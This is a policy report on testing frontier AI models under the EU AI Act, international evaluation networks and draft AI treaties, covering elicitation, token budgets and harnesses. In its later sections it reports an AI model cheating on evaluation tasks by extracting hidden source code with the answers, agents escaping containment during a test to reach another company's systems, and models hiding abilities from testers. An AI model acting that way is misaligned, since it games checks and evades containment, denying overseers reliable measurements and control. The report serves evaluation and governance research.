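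The AI Act bans certain uses of AI, but it doesn't ban models for being too capable. It regulates high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have extra duties, including testing them for systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The law contains no testing protocol. A code of practice describes how developers should elicit a model's capabilities, and the Commission chooses its own methods when it tests a model.

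### The threshold for the most advanced models

The European Commission's page *Article 51* gives the main threshold. Regulators presume that a model belongs to the most advanced group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer can contest this presumption.

Unlike a test result, a count of operations does not depend on anyone's harness. But it measures the computation that went into a model and not what the model can do, so the threshold can become both too high and too low. Suppose better training methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. A developer could then use 5 × 10^24 operations in 2026, half the threshold, to match a model that needed 2 × 10^25 in 2024. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware would let companies far behind the leaders exceed 10^25. The experts who wrote the code's safety chapter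 assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. They warned that the threshold might not stay appropriate for long, in a statement on an AI Act website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks and indicators by a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under a power granted in a law. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions additional thresholds as another option. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, any benchmark should strongly predict a model's capabilities and risks. If the Commission added a benchmark score, it would also have to specify the harness.

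Article 97 of the Act sets out the procedure. Its current wording comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission sends the delegated act to Parliament and the Council, and either can stop it by objecting within three months or extend that period by another three months. If both tell the Commission that they won't object, the act can enter into force sooner. Under the EU's founding treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. The procedure resembles tacit acceptance, but no single government can delay the change as Russia delayed the Novichok listing.

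The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before it expires. Either can revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold so far, and its online text of Article 51 still gives 10^25 floating-point operations.

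The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as how many users it has and which tools it can use. This power serves a similar purpose to the general ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers poisons missing from the schedules. It is easier on developers, however, because the extra duties start only after the Commission has named the model. An AI treaty could do the same, so that a developer would not be in breach because someone outside the company had found a better prompt.

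### What the code of practice requires on elicitation

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), three chairs and six vice-chairs of working groups that the Commission had set up, wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to the law firm AKD's summary, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these independent experts consulted a range of interested groups and published the code on 10 July 2025. That was ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May, reproduced in *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, even though the code did not need ratification.

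The code's third appendix covers model evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the part on elicitation. Companies that sign the code must use methods that are at least state of the art and that keep the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers low. The methods must also match what potential attackers could do with the model and how the developer expects people to use it. Examples include fine-tuning the model and changing the computing time, rate limits, tools, prompts and scaffolding (also called a harness).

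The phrase "state-of-the-art" refers to the field's best practice at any given time. After OpenAI reported in July 2026 that two settings had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a company testing a similar model without them would have struggled to call its methods state-of-the-art, even though nobody had amended the code. The requirement to match expected use has the same effect if customers can turn on those settings. A treaty annex with similar wording would not name a specific harness that could become obsolete.

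The disadvantage is that two competent testers can disagree about what the state of the art is, and a developer may know methods that it hasn't published. The requirement to match potential attackers is also open to interpretation, because developers do their own risk modelling under the code. One company might assume an attacker has a week, and another an afternoon. These differences matter less for a duty to assess risk than they would for a red line.

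Published results show how much room the code leaves developers in choosing test methods. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about their methods. Its examples include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cybersecurity tests, and "pass@5" results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so the results are not comparable with those of a company that allowed only one attempt.

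METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, wrote an example of the safety framework that a company might adopt under the code (METR, 2025). The example requires state-of-the-art elicitation and sets points during development for lighter and fuller evaluations. It also includes safety margins, which means the company acts before a model's score reaches the dangerous level, in case the testers have missed something. A margin can protect against small improvements in elicitation, but few companies would accept one wide enough to cover a threefold improvement. The example also includes triggers for reassessing the framework and a log of changes, so a company can update its methods without waiting for a new edition of the code.

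According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test their models. A company can skip this if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Whether two models are similarly safe depends partly on their benchmark scores, so weak elicitation could also help a model qualify for the exemption.

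### How the code can change

Signing the code is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer can show in other ways that it meets its legal duties. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The law still binds both companies, but Meta never promised to follow the code's appendix on elicitation.

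The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included an appendix of recommendations on how the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, should review and adapt the code. The legal duty is weaker. Article 56(8), in the copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews "as appropriate", particularly when new standards emerge, but sets no interval and no event that must trigger a review. The parties to the Paris Agreement chose equally loose wording for later reviews of their reporting rules. The code also calls for the AI Office to keep publishing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops. No revised edition of the code appears to have come out by December 2026, more than a year after the first.

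The Omnibus changed the code's legal status. The original Act let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a rule for putting a law into effect. Legislators removed this power in July 2026 because codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code covers the legal duties, taking the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. The experts could therefore revise the elicitation appendix without a formal vote by governments, but companies could refuse to sign the new edition. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can impose common rules by implementing act.

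### The late standards

Standards carry more legal weight than the code. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. If a company follows one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may use other methods but must then prove that they are good enough.

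In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the Commission replaced its request with a revised one. The standards cover systems such as job-screening software, not the dangerous abilities of general-purpose models. They are still a useful precedent for an AI treaty, because many organisations had to agree on how to turn broad legal requirements into detailed technical ones.

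In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their usual procedure, which has a public enquiry on the draft followed by a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well and leave any comments for the next edition. A small group would also finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The two bodies called the change exceptional and temporary.

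CEN and CENELEC published the first standard for the Act, EN 18286, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard, which means it covers how a company organises its work. Detailed requirements on matters such as a system's accuracy belong to other standards in the series, none of which had come out by the end of that month.

A published standard has no legal effect until the European Commission has checked whether it accurately reflects the law, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it began to apply under the Act 94 days later, on 14 October. It began to apply almost three and a half years after the first request.

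Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss a deadline or deliver something inadequate. A company that follows them benefits from the same presumption of conformity. But the Commission did not have them ready in time either, and the Omnibus legislators listed this delay among their reasons for postponing the duties. The power to step in is of limited use if the regulator lacks people who can write the specifications.

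### Postponing the duties

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the dates depend on whether the standards and other guidance were available, with final dates after which the duties would apply anyway. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that they agreed on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, a delay of 12 months. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

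Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same choice between a red line that takes effect on a fixed date and one that waits for the testing protocol. Waiting would reward any state that stalled the drafting. A fixed date would remove that reward but could leave the parties with a binding limit and no agreed way to measure compliance. They might also postpone the date, as EU legislators did. Agreeing on new dates was probably easier for the legislators than agreeing on the content of the standards, because they could postpone the duties without settling any technical questions.

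An interim protocol is a safer alternative, and CEN and CENELEC took a step towards one when they decided to publish first editions and deal with comments later.

### The Commission's own evaluations

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models, including by testing the models itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model, after consulting the AI Board, when it lacks the information to judge whether the developer is complying. It may also test a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

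Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model through its programming interface, as well as to its source code, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computers that run it. It can ask for the same access as the developer's own staff, and for the right to inspect and alter the system's state during a test. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation. With access to the weights, testers could use fine-tuning, the only method that recovered the hidden coding ability in *The Elicitation Game*.

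The Commission can also order a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This helps keep the test tasks secret so the testers can reuse them. The Commission may appoint outside experts, who must be independent of the developers.

The AI Act does not specify a test, a harness or a number of attempts, so the AI Office can adopt a new elicitation method as soon as it learns of one, without amending any legal text. Legislators could leave the method open because the Act sets no numerical red line for capabilities. A high score is evidence about a risk, and the Commission still has to show that the developer broke a duty. If the Act did set a numerical red line, testers who were free to choose the method would in effect also choose the limit.

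If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open proceedings, and the developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, based on initial evidence of a breach. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

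The Commission produced these rules quickly. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reports that the draft was open for public comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026. The final text entered into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, five months after the draft and eight days after the enforcement powers began.

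### Speed, legal force and the power to block

| Route | Legal force | Who can block a change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the Act | binds everyone it covers | Parliament or the Council | about 8 months for the Omnibus |
| Delegated act on the threshold | binds everyone it covers | Parliament or the Council, by objecting | 3 to 6 months after the Commission adopts it, or less |
| Implementing act on evaluations | binds everyone it covers | a committee of member states, by a qualified majority | 5 months from published draft |
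| Code of practice | voluntary | the Commission, by finding it inadequate, or any company for itself | published 10 weeks late, apparently never revised |
| Harmonised standard | voluntary, but creates a presumption of compliance | the standards bodies' members, or the Commission by not citing it | almost 3½ years for the first |
| Method for the Commission's own tests | none by itself | nobody, though a court can review the resulting decision | immediate |

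The slowest route required the most organisations to agree on detailed technical text. The quickest routes either needed no vote or had a single body, with staff and a deadline, write the draft. The number of cases is small, and the comparison favours the Omnibus because its most urgent job was to change some dates. Still, the comparison suggests that a treaty's drafting procedure can delay an annex more than its amendment clause does. For example, a three-month objection period in an AI treaty would achieve little if experts needed three years to write the protocol.

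### What a treaty would lack

The EU's system depends on institutions that few treaties have. A delegated act applies directly in every member state, including those whose governments opposed it, and no state can opt out. The nearest treaty equivalent is an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. States must enforce adjustments against their own companies, whereas the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models directly.

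The Court of Justice can also settle disputes over what counts as a technical change. Under the EU's founding treaties, legislators may delegate only the non-essential elements of a law, and the Court can annul a measure that exceeds this limit. In 2012 it annulled a Council decision on patrols at the EU's sea borders because the decision gave border guards new enforcement powers, which only the legislature could grant. The Court kept the rules in effect until the legislature replaced them. Parties to an AI treaty could accept a tribunal with similar powers, but the governments with the strongest AI developers would be least likely to agree.

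A treaty could more easily copy the limits on the Commission's delegated power. Its parties could give a technical body a fixed-term power to change the protocol, renew that power automatically unless a large majority objected, and keep existing editions in force if they withdrew the power. Governments could then stop a body that had exceeded its powers, but they would not have a veto over each new test.

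EU governments also had less to lose by giving the Commission these powers. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so the governments were mostly letting the Commission regulate other countries' companies. They also kept AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes outside the Act. The United States and China would be giving a treaty body power over their own companies, and a red line on breaking into computer networks would cover abilities that their armed forces and intelligence services want.

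## The AI evaluators' network and the draft AI agreements

As of December 2026, no international body has the power to test AI models or to set binding rules for testing them. Government evaluation institutes cooperate in a network that publishes advice and has worked on what a testing protocol might contain. Researchers have written draft agreements that address who could change a protocol, but no government has adopted them.

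### The network and its members

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member, so a protocol adopted by all ten would still not cover the American developers' main rivals.

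The British member, the AI Security Institute (AISI), coordinates the network in 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, where members agreed that evaluators should state what they want to measure before they start and describe how they elicited the model's abilities in each test. Members did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be, or on how much evaluators should publish about methods that could help others reproduce a dangerous ability.

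The network's first guide followed in July 2026, about seven months after the meeting. It appeared quickly partly because it isn't binding, so no government had to ask what it would cost its own companies. The drafters also built on a document from NIST, the American standards agency, and refer readers to it throughout for detail. They cite its first public draft. A treaty annex that referred to the network's guide would therefore depend on a text that one government can rewrite.

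Membership does not guarantee access to models either. For a time the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving the British institute early access for safety testing. It lifted the block on 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

### Elicitation in the guide

Evaluators should set aside perhaps two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves, separate from those used for tuning and for the reported score. An evaluator with 200 questions might use 4 to explore, 146 to tune and 50 for the score.

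The split leaves few questions for judging the model. If the model answers 40 of the last 50 correctly, it scores 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 69 to 91 percent. A treaty threshold of 75 percent falls inside that interval. The evaluator would need about 680 fresh questions to narrow the margin to three points either way. The guide allows a smaller tuning share when questions are plentiful and recommends reporting the uncertainty. A treaty would also have to specify whether a model crosses the threshold when its score does, or only when the whole interval does.

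Evaluators should record every change they make to the protocol, the reason for it and its effect on the score, along with the settings they tried and discarded. They should also keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. An outsider could then judge whether a low score came from a weak model or from too little effort by the testers, much as the OPCW judges a laboratory by its supporting data.

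The network's guide lets evaluators choose the most important test settings but recommends that they report them. Evaluators should state the level of reasoning effort they used, because higher effort generally raises scores and costs more. They should also state whether the developer's safeguards were on and describe any attempts to get around them. A treaty that banned an AI ability would have to specify these settings, presumably high effort with the safeguards off, because someone who stole the model could try to remove the safeguards.

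The guide also recommends numbering each version of a test in three parts, as in 1.0.0. The first number changes for a significant redesign, the second for an addition or adjustment, and the third for a bug fix. A treaty could let the staff publish minor changes and have the parties vote on major ones. The size of the change in results would be a better basis for choosing the procedure than the version number, because even a bug fix can have large effects. If a scoring program had been rejecting correct answers, for example, fixing it would raise models' scores and could push some of them over a red line.

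Some of the guide's checks would work badly under a ban. A company that hosts a model may serve a degraded version, for example one with lower numerical precision, so the guide advises evaluators to compare their first results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This comparison is useful while developers want high scores, but a developer that wanted its model to pass a red-line test could publish a low score and serve a weakened version that matched it.

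### What the guide leaves out

The guide covers tests that a program or another model grades automatically, mostly existing ones. It does not explain how to build new tests or discuss fine-tuning, which is needed to reveal some hidden abilities. It also excludes safeguard testing, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a given way.

Two other exclusions matter more for a treaty. The first is agent evaluations, which would include any test of whether a model can break into a network. According to the guide, many of its practices still apply to agents, but it leaves the design of the harness and the isolated test environment to other documents. The second is the interpretation of results. An evaluator who follows the guide can produce a well-documented score of 62 percent but has no guidance on whether a model with that score is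 dangerous.

The network plans to fill the first gap. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members were to agree on further guidance, with particular attention to agents, after a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

Agent tests also need containment rules because the tests themselves can cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists this among several incidents during testing, before the AI systems reached customers. In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed a call for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, attributes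 the incidents mainly to engineering failures. Either view would support a containment rule in a testing annex, since better elicitation makes agents more capable during tests.

The network has no shared set of secret test questions. Its American member, a centre at NIST, works with Scale AI on a chemistry test called DualChem, which has 600 questions that models are not supposed to have seen, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The Canadian institute has argued for publishing as much as possible about methods while withholding hazardous data and details of successful attacks. A treaty could likewise publish its testing protocol and keep the questions secret, but governments may not trust a rival's institute to hold them.

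### Updating clauses in two draft agreements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties, and require approval for smaller runs above 10^22. A second draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its revision clause, Article XIV, shares much of its wording with MIRI's but distributes power differently.

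| | MIRI draft | Treaty on the book's site |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a technical change | the Coalition Technical Body | the Technical Secretariat |
| What it needs | no veto from any member of the Executive Council | a majority of the Executive Council |
| Emergency changes | the technical body's head can act at once, for 30 days | none in the revision clause |
| Who can propose an amendment to the main text | the Council; other parties can only recommend one | any party, if a third of the parties support considering it |
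| What adopts the amendment | consensus of the Council | acceptance by every party, or no rejection within 90 days if the Council recommends it |
| Review conference | every three years | every three years |

In MIRI's draft, the Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and may expand. A majority of two is both members, so a majority rule makes updating easier only if the Council grows. With three members, two could outvote the third, and each new member makes it more likely that a superpower loses a vote.

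The two drafts also differ in who can approve or block changes. Under the draft on the book's site, technical changes need a majority of the Council, while a single party can block an amendment to the main text. Under MIRI's draft, both kinds of change depend on the same few governments, and an amendment binds every other party without a vote or ratification. A party that objects can leave on 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. This process is quick if Washington and Beijing agree, but other governments might hesitate to join on those terms.

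In MIRI's draft, an ordinary technical change seems to stand unless a Council member vetoes it, although one clause has the technical body "propose" changes and another has it make them. An emergency change, by contrast, lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. For example, if a new training method suddenly produced much more capable models, the head of the technical body could lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 operations the same day, but it would return to 10^24 a month later if either superpower refused to confirm the change. The article does not settle whether the head could then issue the same emergency change again.

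Scher and colleagues regard the veto as a strength, because no single government can weaken the limits under short-term pressure. But a fixed limit on computation, like the EU's, weakens as algorithms improve, so the Council would have to lower it from time to time, and either government could veto that. The drafters' main answer is to restrict research that improves AI, which would slow this weakening. But they want to cover advances in inference, the running of a trained model, so the restrictions could also apply to work on elicitation, the methods testers need to get more out of an existing model. The draft would let the technical body classify some research as monitored instead of forbidden, and elicitation would be an obvious candidate.

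For more flexibility, MIRI suggests adding language like Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments used to list the Novichok agents. MIRI's draft already separates technical changes from amendments, so Article XV would mainly add deadlines and the option to appeal to a conference of all the members. The draft has no such conference with power to decide, and creating one would let other countries outvote the United States and China.

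The rules for changing test methods are lighter. Under Article XIII, the technical body chooses the methods for testing models and may update them. According to the commentary, new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better. The Council's general veto presumably still applies. The clause can be short because no model becomes illegal by failing these tests. The results inform decisions about whether to change the limits on computation and research. If the agreement set a red line based on ability, the same clause would give the technical body power over which models were lawful, and the superpowers would probably want much more in the text.

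### An agreement with an end date

If governments intend to relax a limit one day, they need a test for when to do so. In a July 2026 workshop paper in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed eight sets of treaties, on subjects from battleships to the ozone layer. None specified the conditions under which its purpose would be complete. They mainly regulated how a state could leave.

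He recommends a five-year limit on training computation. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The parties would have to agree to the conditions. If they could not, they might extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far.

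Deadlock would have opposite effects under the two proposals. MIRI's agreement has unlimited duration, so a government that blocks a change keeps the existing limit in force. Under Finke's terms, the limit appears to lapse if the parties agree on nothing, so a government that expected to win a race in the sixth year could end the limit by rejecting every condition the organisation proposed.

Finke prefers a limit on computation to one on ability because he finds no specification of capability levels that would hold up against developers trying to get round it. His design postpones that problem, because the conditions for relaxing the limit may depend on tests. One of his examples shows how such a condition could fail. Researchers paid testers to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten test cases. In about 3,000 hours of work, no tester succeeded on all ten. When the researchers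 opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the condition had been that no tester could defeat all ten in the original hours, the parties would have relaxed the limit just before learning that the safeguards could be broken.

### Where governments stand

In September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and common standards. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI crosses agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Within the evaluators' network, Australia, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission supported the call, while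 the four other members did not. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

Days later Singapore proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Its foreign minister argued that setting standards and verification need different institutions, and cited the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, as a model for standards and the IAEA as a model for verification. For AI tests, this separation would slow updates to the standards, because testers learn how to elicit a model's capabilities better by running it, and a standards body that ran no models would learn of these improvements late. The minister wanted to start with scientific cooperation on comparable testing methods. The network already does similar work, but a UN convention could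 include China.

At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. He added that AI had some bad elements and needed watching. This policy seems to rule out a body that could change a test over Washington's objection, but not necessarily bilateral arrangements.

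In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The dialogue's subject is broad enough for officials to compare testing practices without promising to adopt each other's. The two presidents also reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included it.

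Researchers are preparing more detailed options. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn AI governance goals into specific claims that each side can check. They discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and caution that these mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. An elicitation protocol would be one way to make a claim about a model's abilities checkable, but only if both governments accepted the same one.

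The UN General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the Assembly to start negotiations on Singapore's convention. According to Biometric Update, such a convention would still have to specify whether one country must recognise an evaluation carried out in another.

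## Speed of treaty updates compared with speed of elicitation gains

The evaluators' network took about seven months to publish a non-binding guide, and a treaty annex would normally take longer. Whether that is too slow depends on how fast AI tests go out of date. Tests go out of date because testers learn to get more out of the same model, and because developers release new models that need larger budgets, other tools or harder tasks. Both push scores up, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

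### More from the same model

The most direct evidence comes from hacking tests. Evaluators limit how much work a model may do on a task, usually measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular, a security company, raised this limit far above the usual settings. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds of action and response. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private tasks, using a tool that condensed earlier work so that a model could continue after filling its memory.

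Older and newer models both solved more tasks with larger budgets, and the newer ones made better use of them. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI suggests that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, so whether it crossed a treaty threshold of 20 percent would depend on the budget used in the test. An attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average, although a full evaluation needs many attempts. The two teams made too few attempts to measure success rates precisely.

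AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of a larger token budget as a change in time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes with 80 percent reliability. For the strongest models, raising the budget, a single number in the testing protocol, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

A larger budget matters much less on some tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same simple harness, let them resubmit answers and compared the usual budgets with larger ones.

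| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
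| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look small partly because their usual budgets are already large. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, with a spread of 11 points around the average. Scores on HealthBench barely changed with a budget 600 times larger, probably because a model cannot easily check its own medical advice. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but not reliably on BOTS v1, another security benchmark. The best model on BOTS v1 used about a tenth as many tokens as some weaker models.

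A treaty body would therefore need to find a large enough token budget for each test. It could easily record how often a model reaches its token limit on tasks it fails, which is a sign that the budget may be too small. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model had reached its limit on about 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed. It is unclear whether the model lacked the ability to do those tasks or only needed more tokens, so a protocol could treat a low score with many such failures as provisional.

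Better harnesses also raise scores, and models can now write them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had three models revise their own harnesses. Each model ran a set of tasks, grouped its failures by cause and proposed small changes to address them. The system kept a change only if it raised the pass rate on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowered it on neither. Scores rose for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 40.6 points. These gains probably overstate the method's benefit, because the models started from a deliberately minimal harness and the system used both sets of tasks to decide which changes to keep.

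The revised harnesses also differed from model to model. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) concludes that no single fixed harness is best for every model, and that tuning one by hand often stalls, or breaks tasks that used to work. An annex that named one harness would therefore suit some models badly from the day it took effect.

But much of the gain from a better harness is in reliability. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compares old and improved harnesses over many runs of the same tasks. On LawBench, where a model has to name the charges in a legal case, the improved harness raised a small model's success rate on a single attempt by 25 percentage points. But with 64 attempts at each of 100 tasks, 53 were solved with the old harness and 56 with the new one. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains disappear when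 the comparison system gets the same budget. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a study in which harnesses differed up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task but only slightly in pass rates.

A protocol with a large budget and many attempts should therefore go out of date more slowly, because testers would already have found much of what a better harness would reveal. But repetition cannot make up for every weakness in a harness. On one question in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the old harness never reached the article with the answer in 128 attempts, while the new one reached it in 125 and answered correctly in 122.

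*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published enhancements such as tools, prompting methods and fine-tuning, and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most enhancements were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some more than 20-fold, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1 percent of the original training. None of these studies followed one frozen model for years as methods improved, so they show how large the gains can be but not how often to expect them.

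### The pace of new models

The best-known measure of pace is METR's time horizon. METR measures or estimates how long software tasks take human experts, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The horizon is the task length at which the model has a given chance of success, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mainly uses 50 percent. According to METR (2026), the horizon of the leading models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

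These rates depend on the test. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, and AISI found that the trend in hacking was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The longest time horizons are the least certain. Only five of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

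In June 2026, a scoring rule made more difference than any of this. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR scored cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
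| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, led it to believe that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress if the doubling time is four months. A testing protocol would have to specify how to score cheating, and the standard rule may be wrong for a red line on hacking, because a model that breaks out of a test to steal the answer may be showing the skill the treaty forbids.

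New models can also become too capable for a test to measure. AISI's longest hacking task would take a person 12 hours, and AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had near-perfect success on its longest tasks even at 2.5 million tokens. This is less of a problem for a fixed red line than for research, because a model that solves every task has plainly crossed the line. It would be a serious problem if the threshold were a comparison with a reference model, because the test couldn't show which of two models with full marks was more capable.

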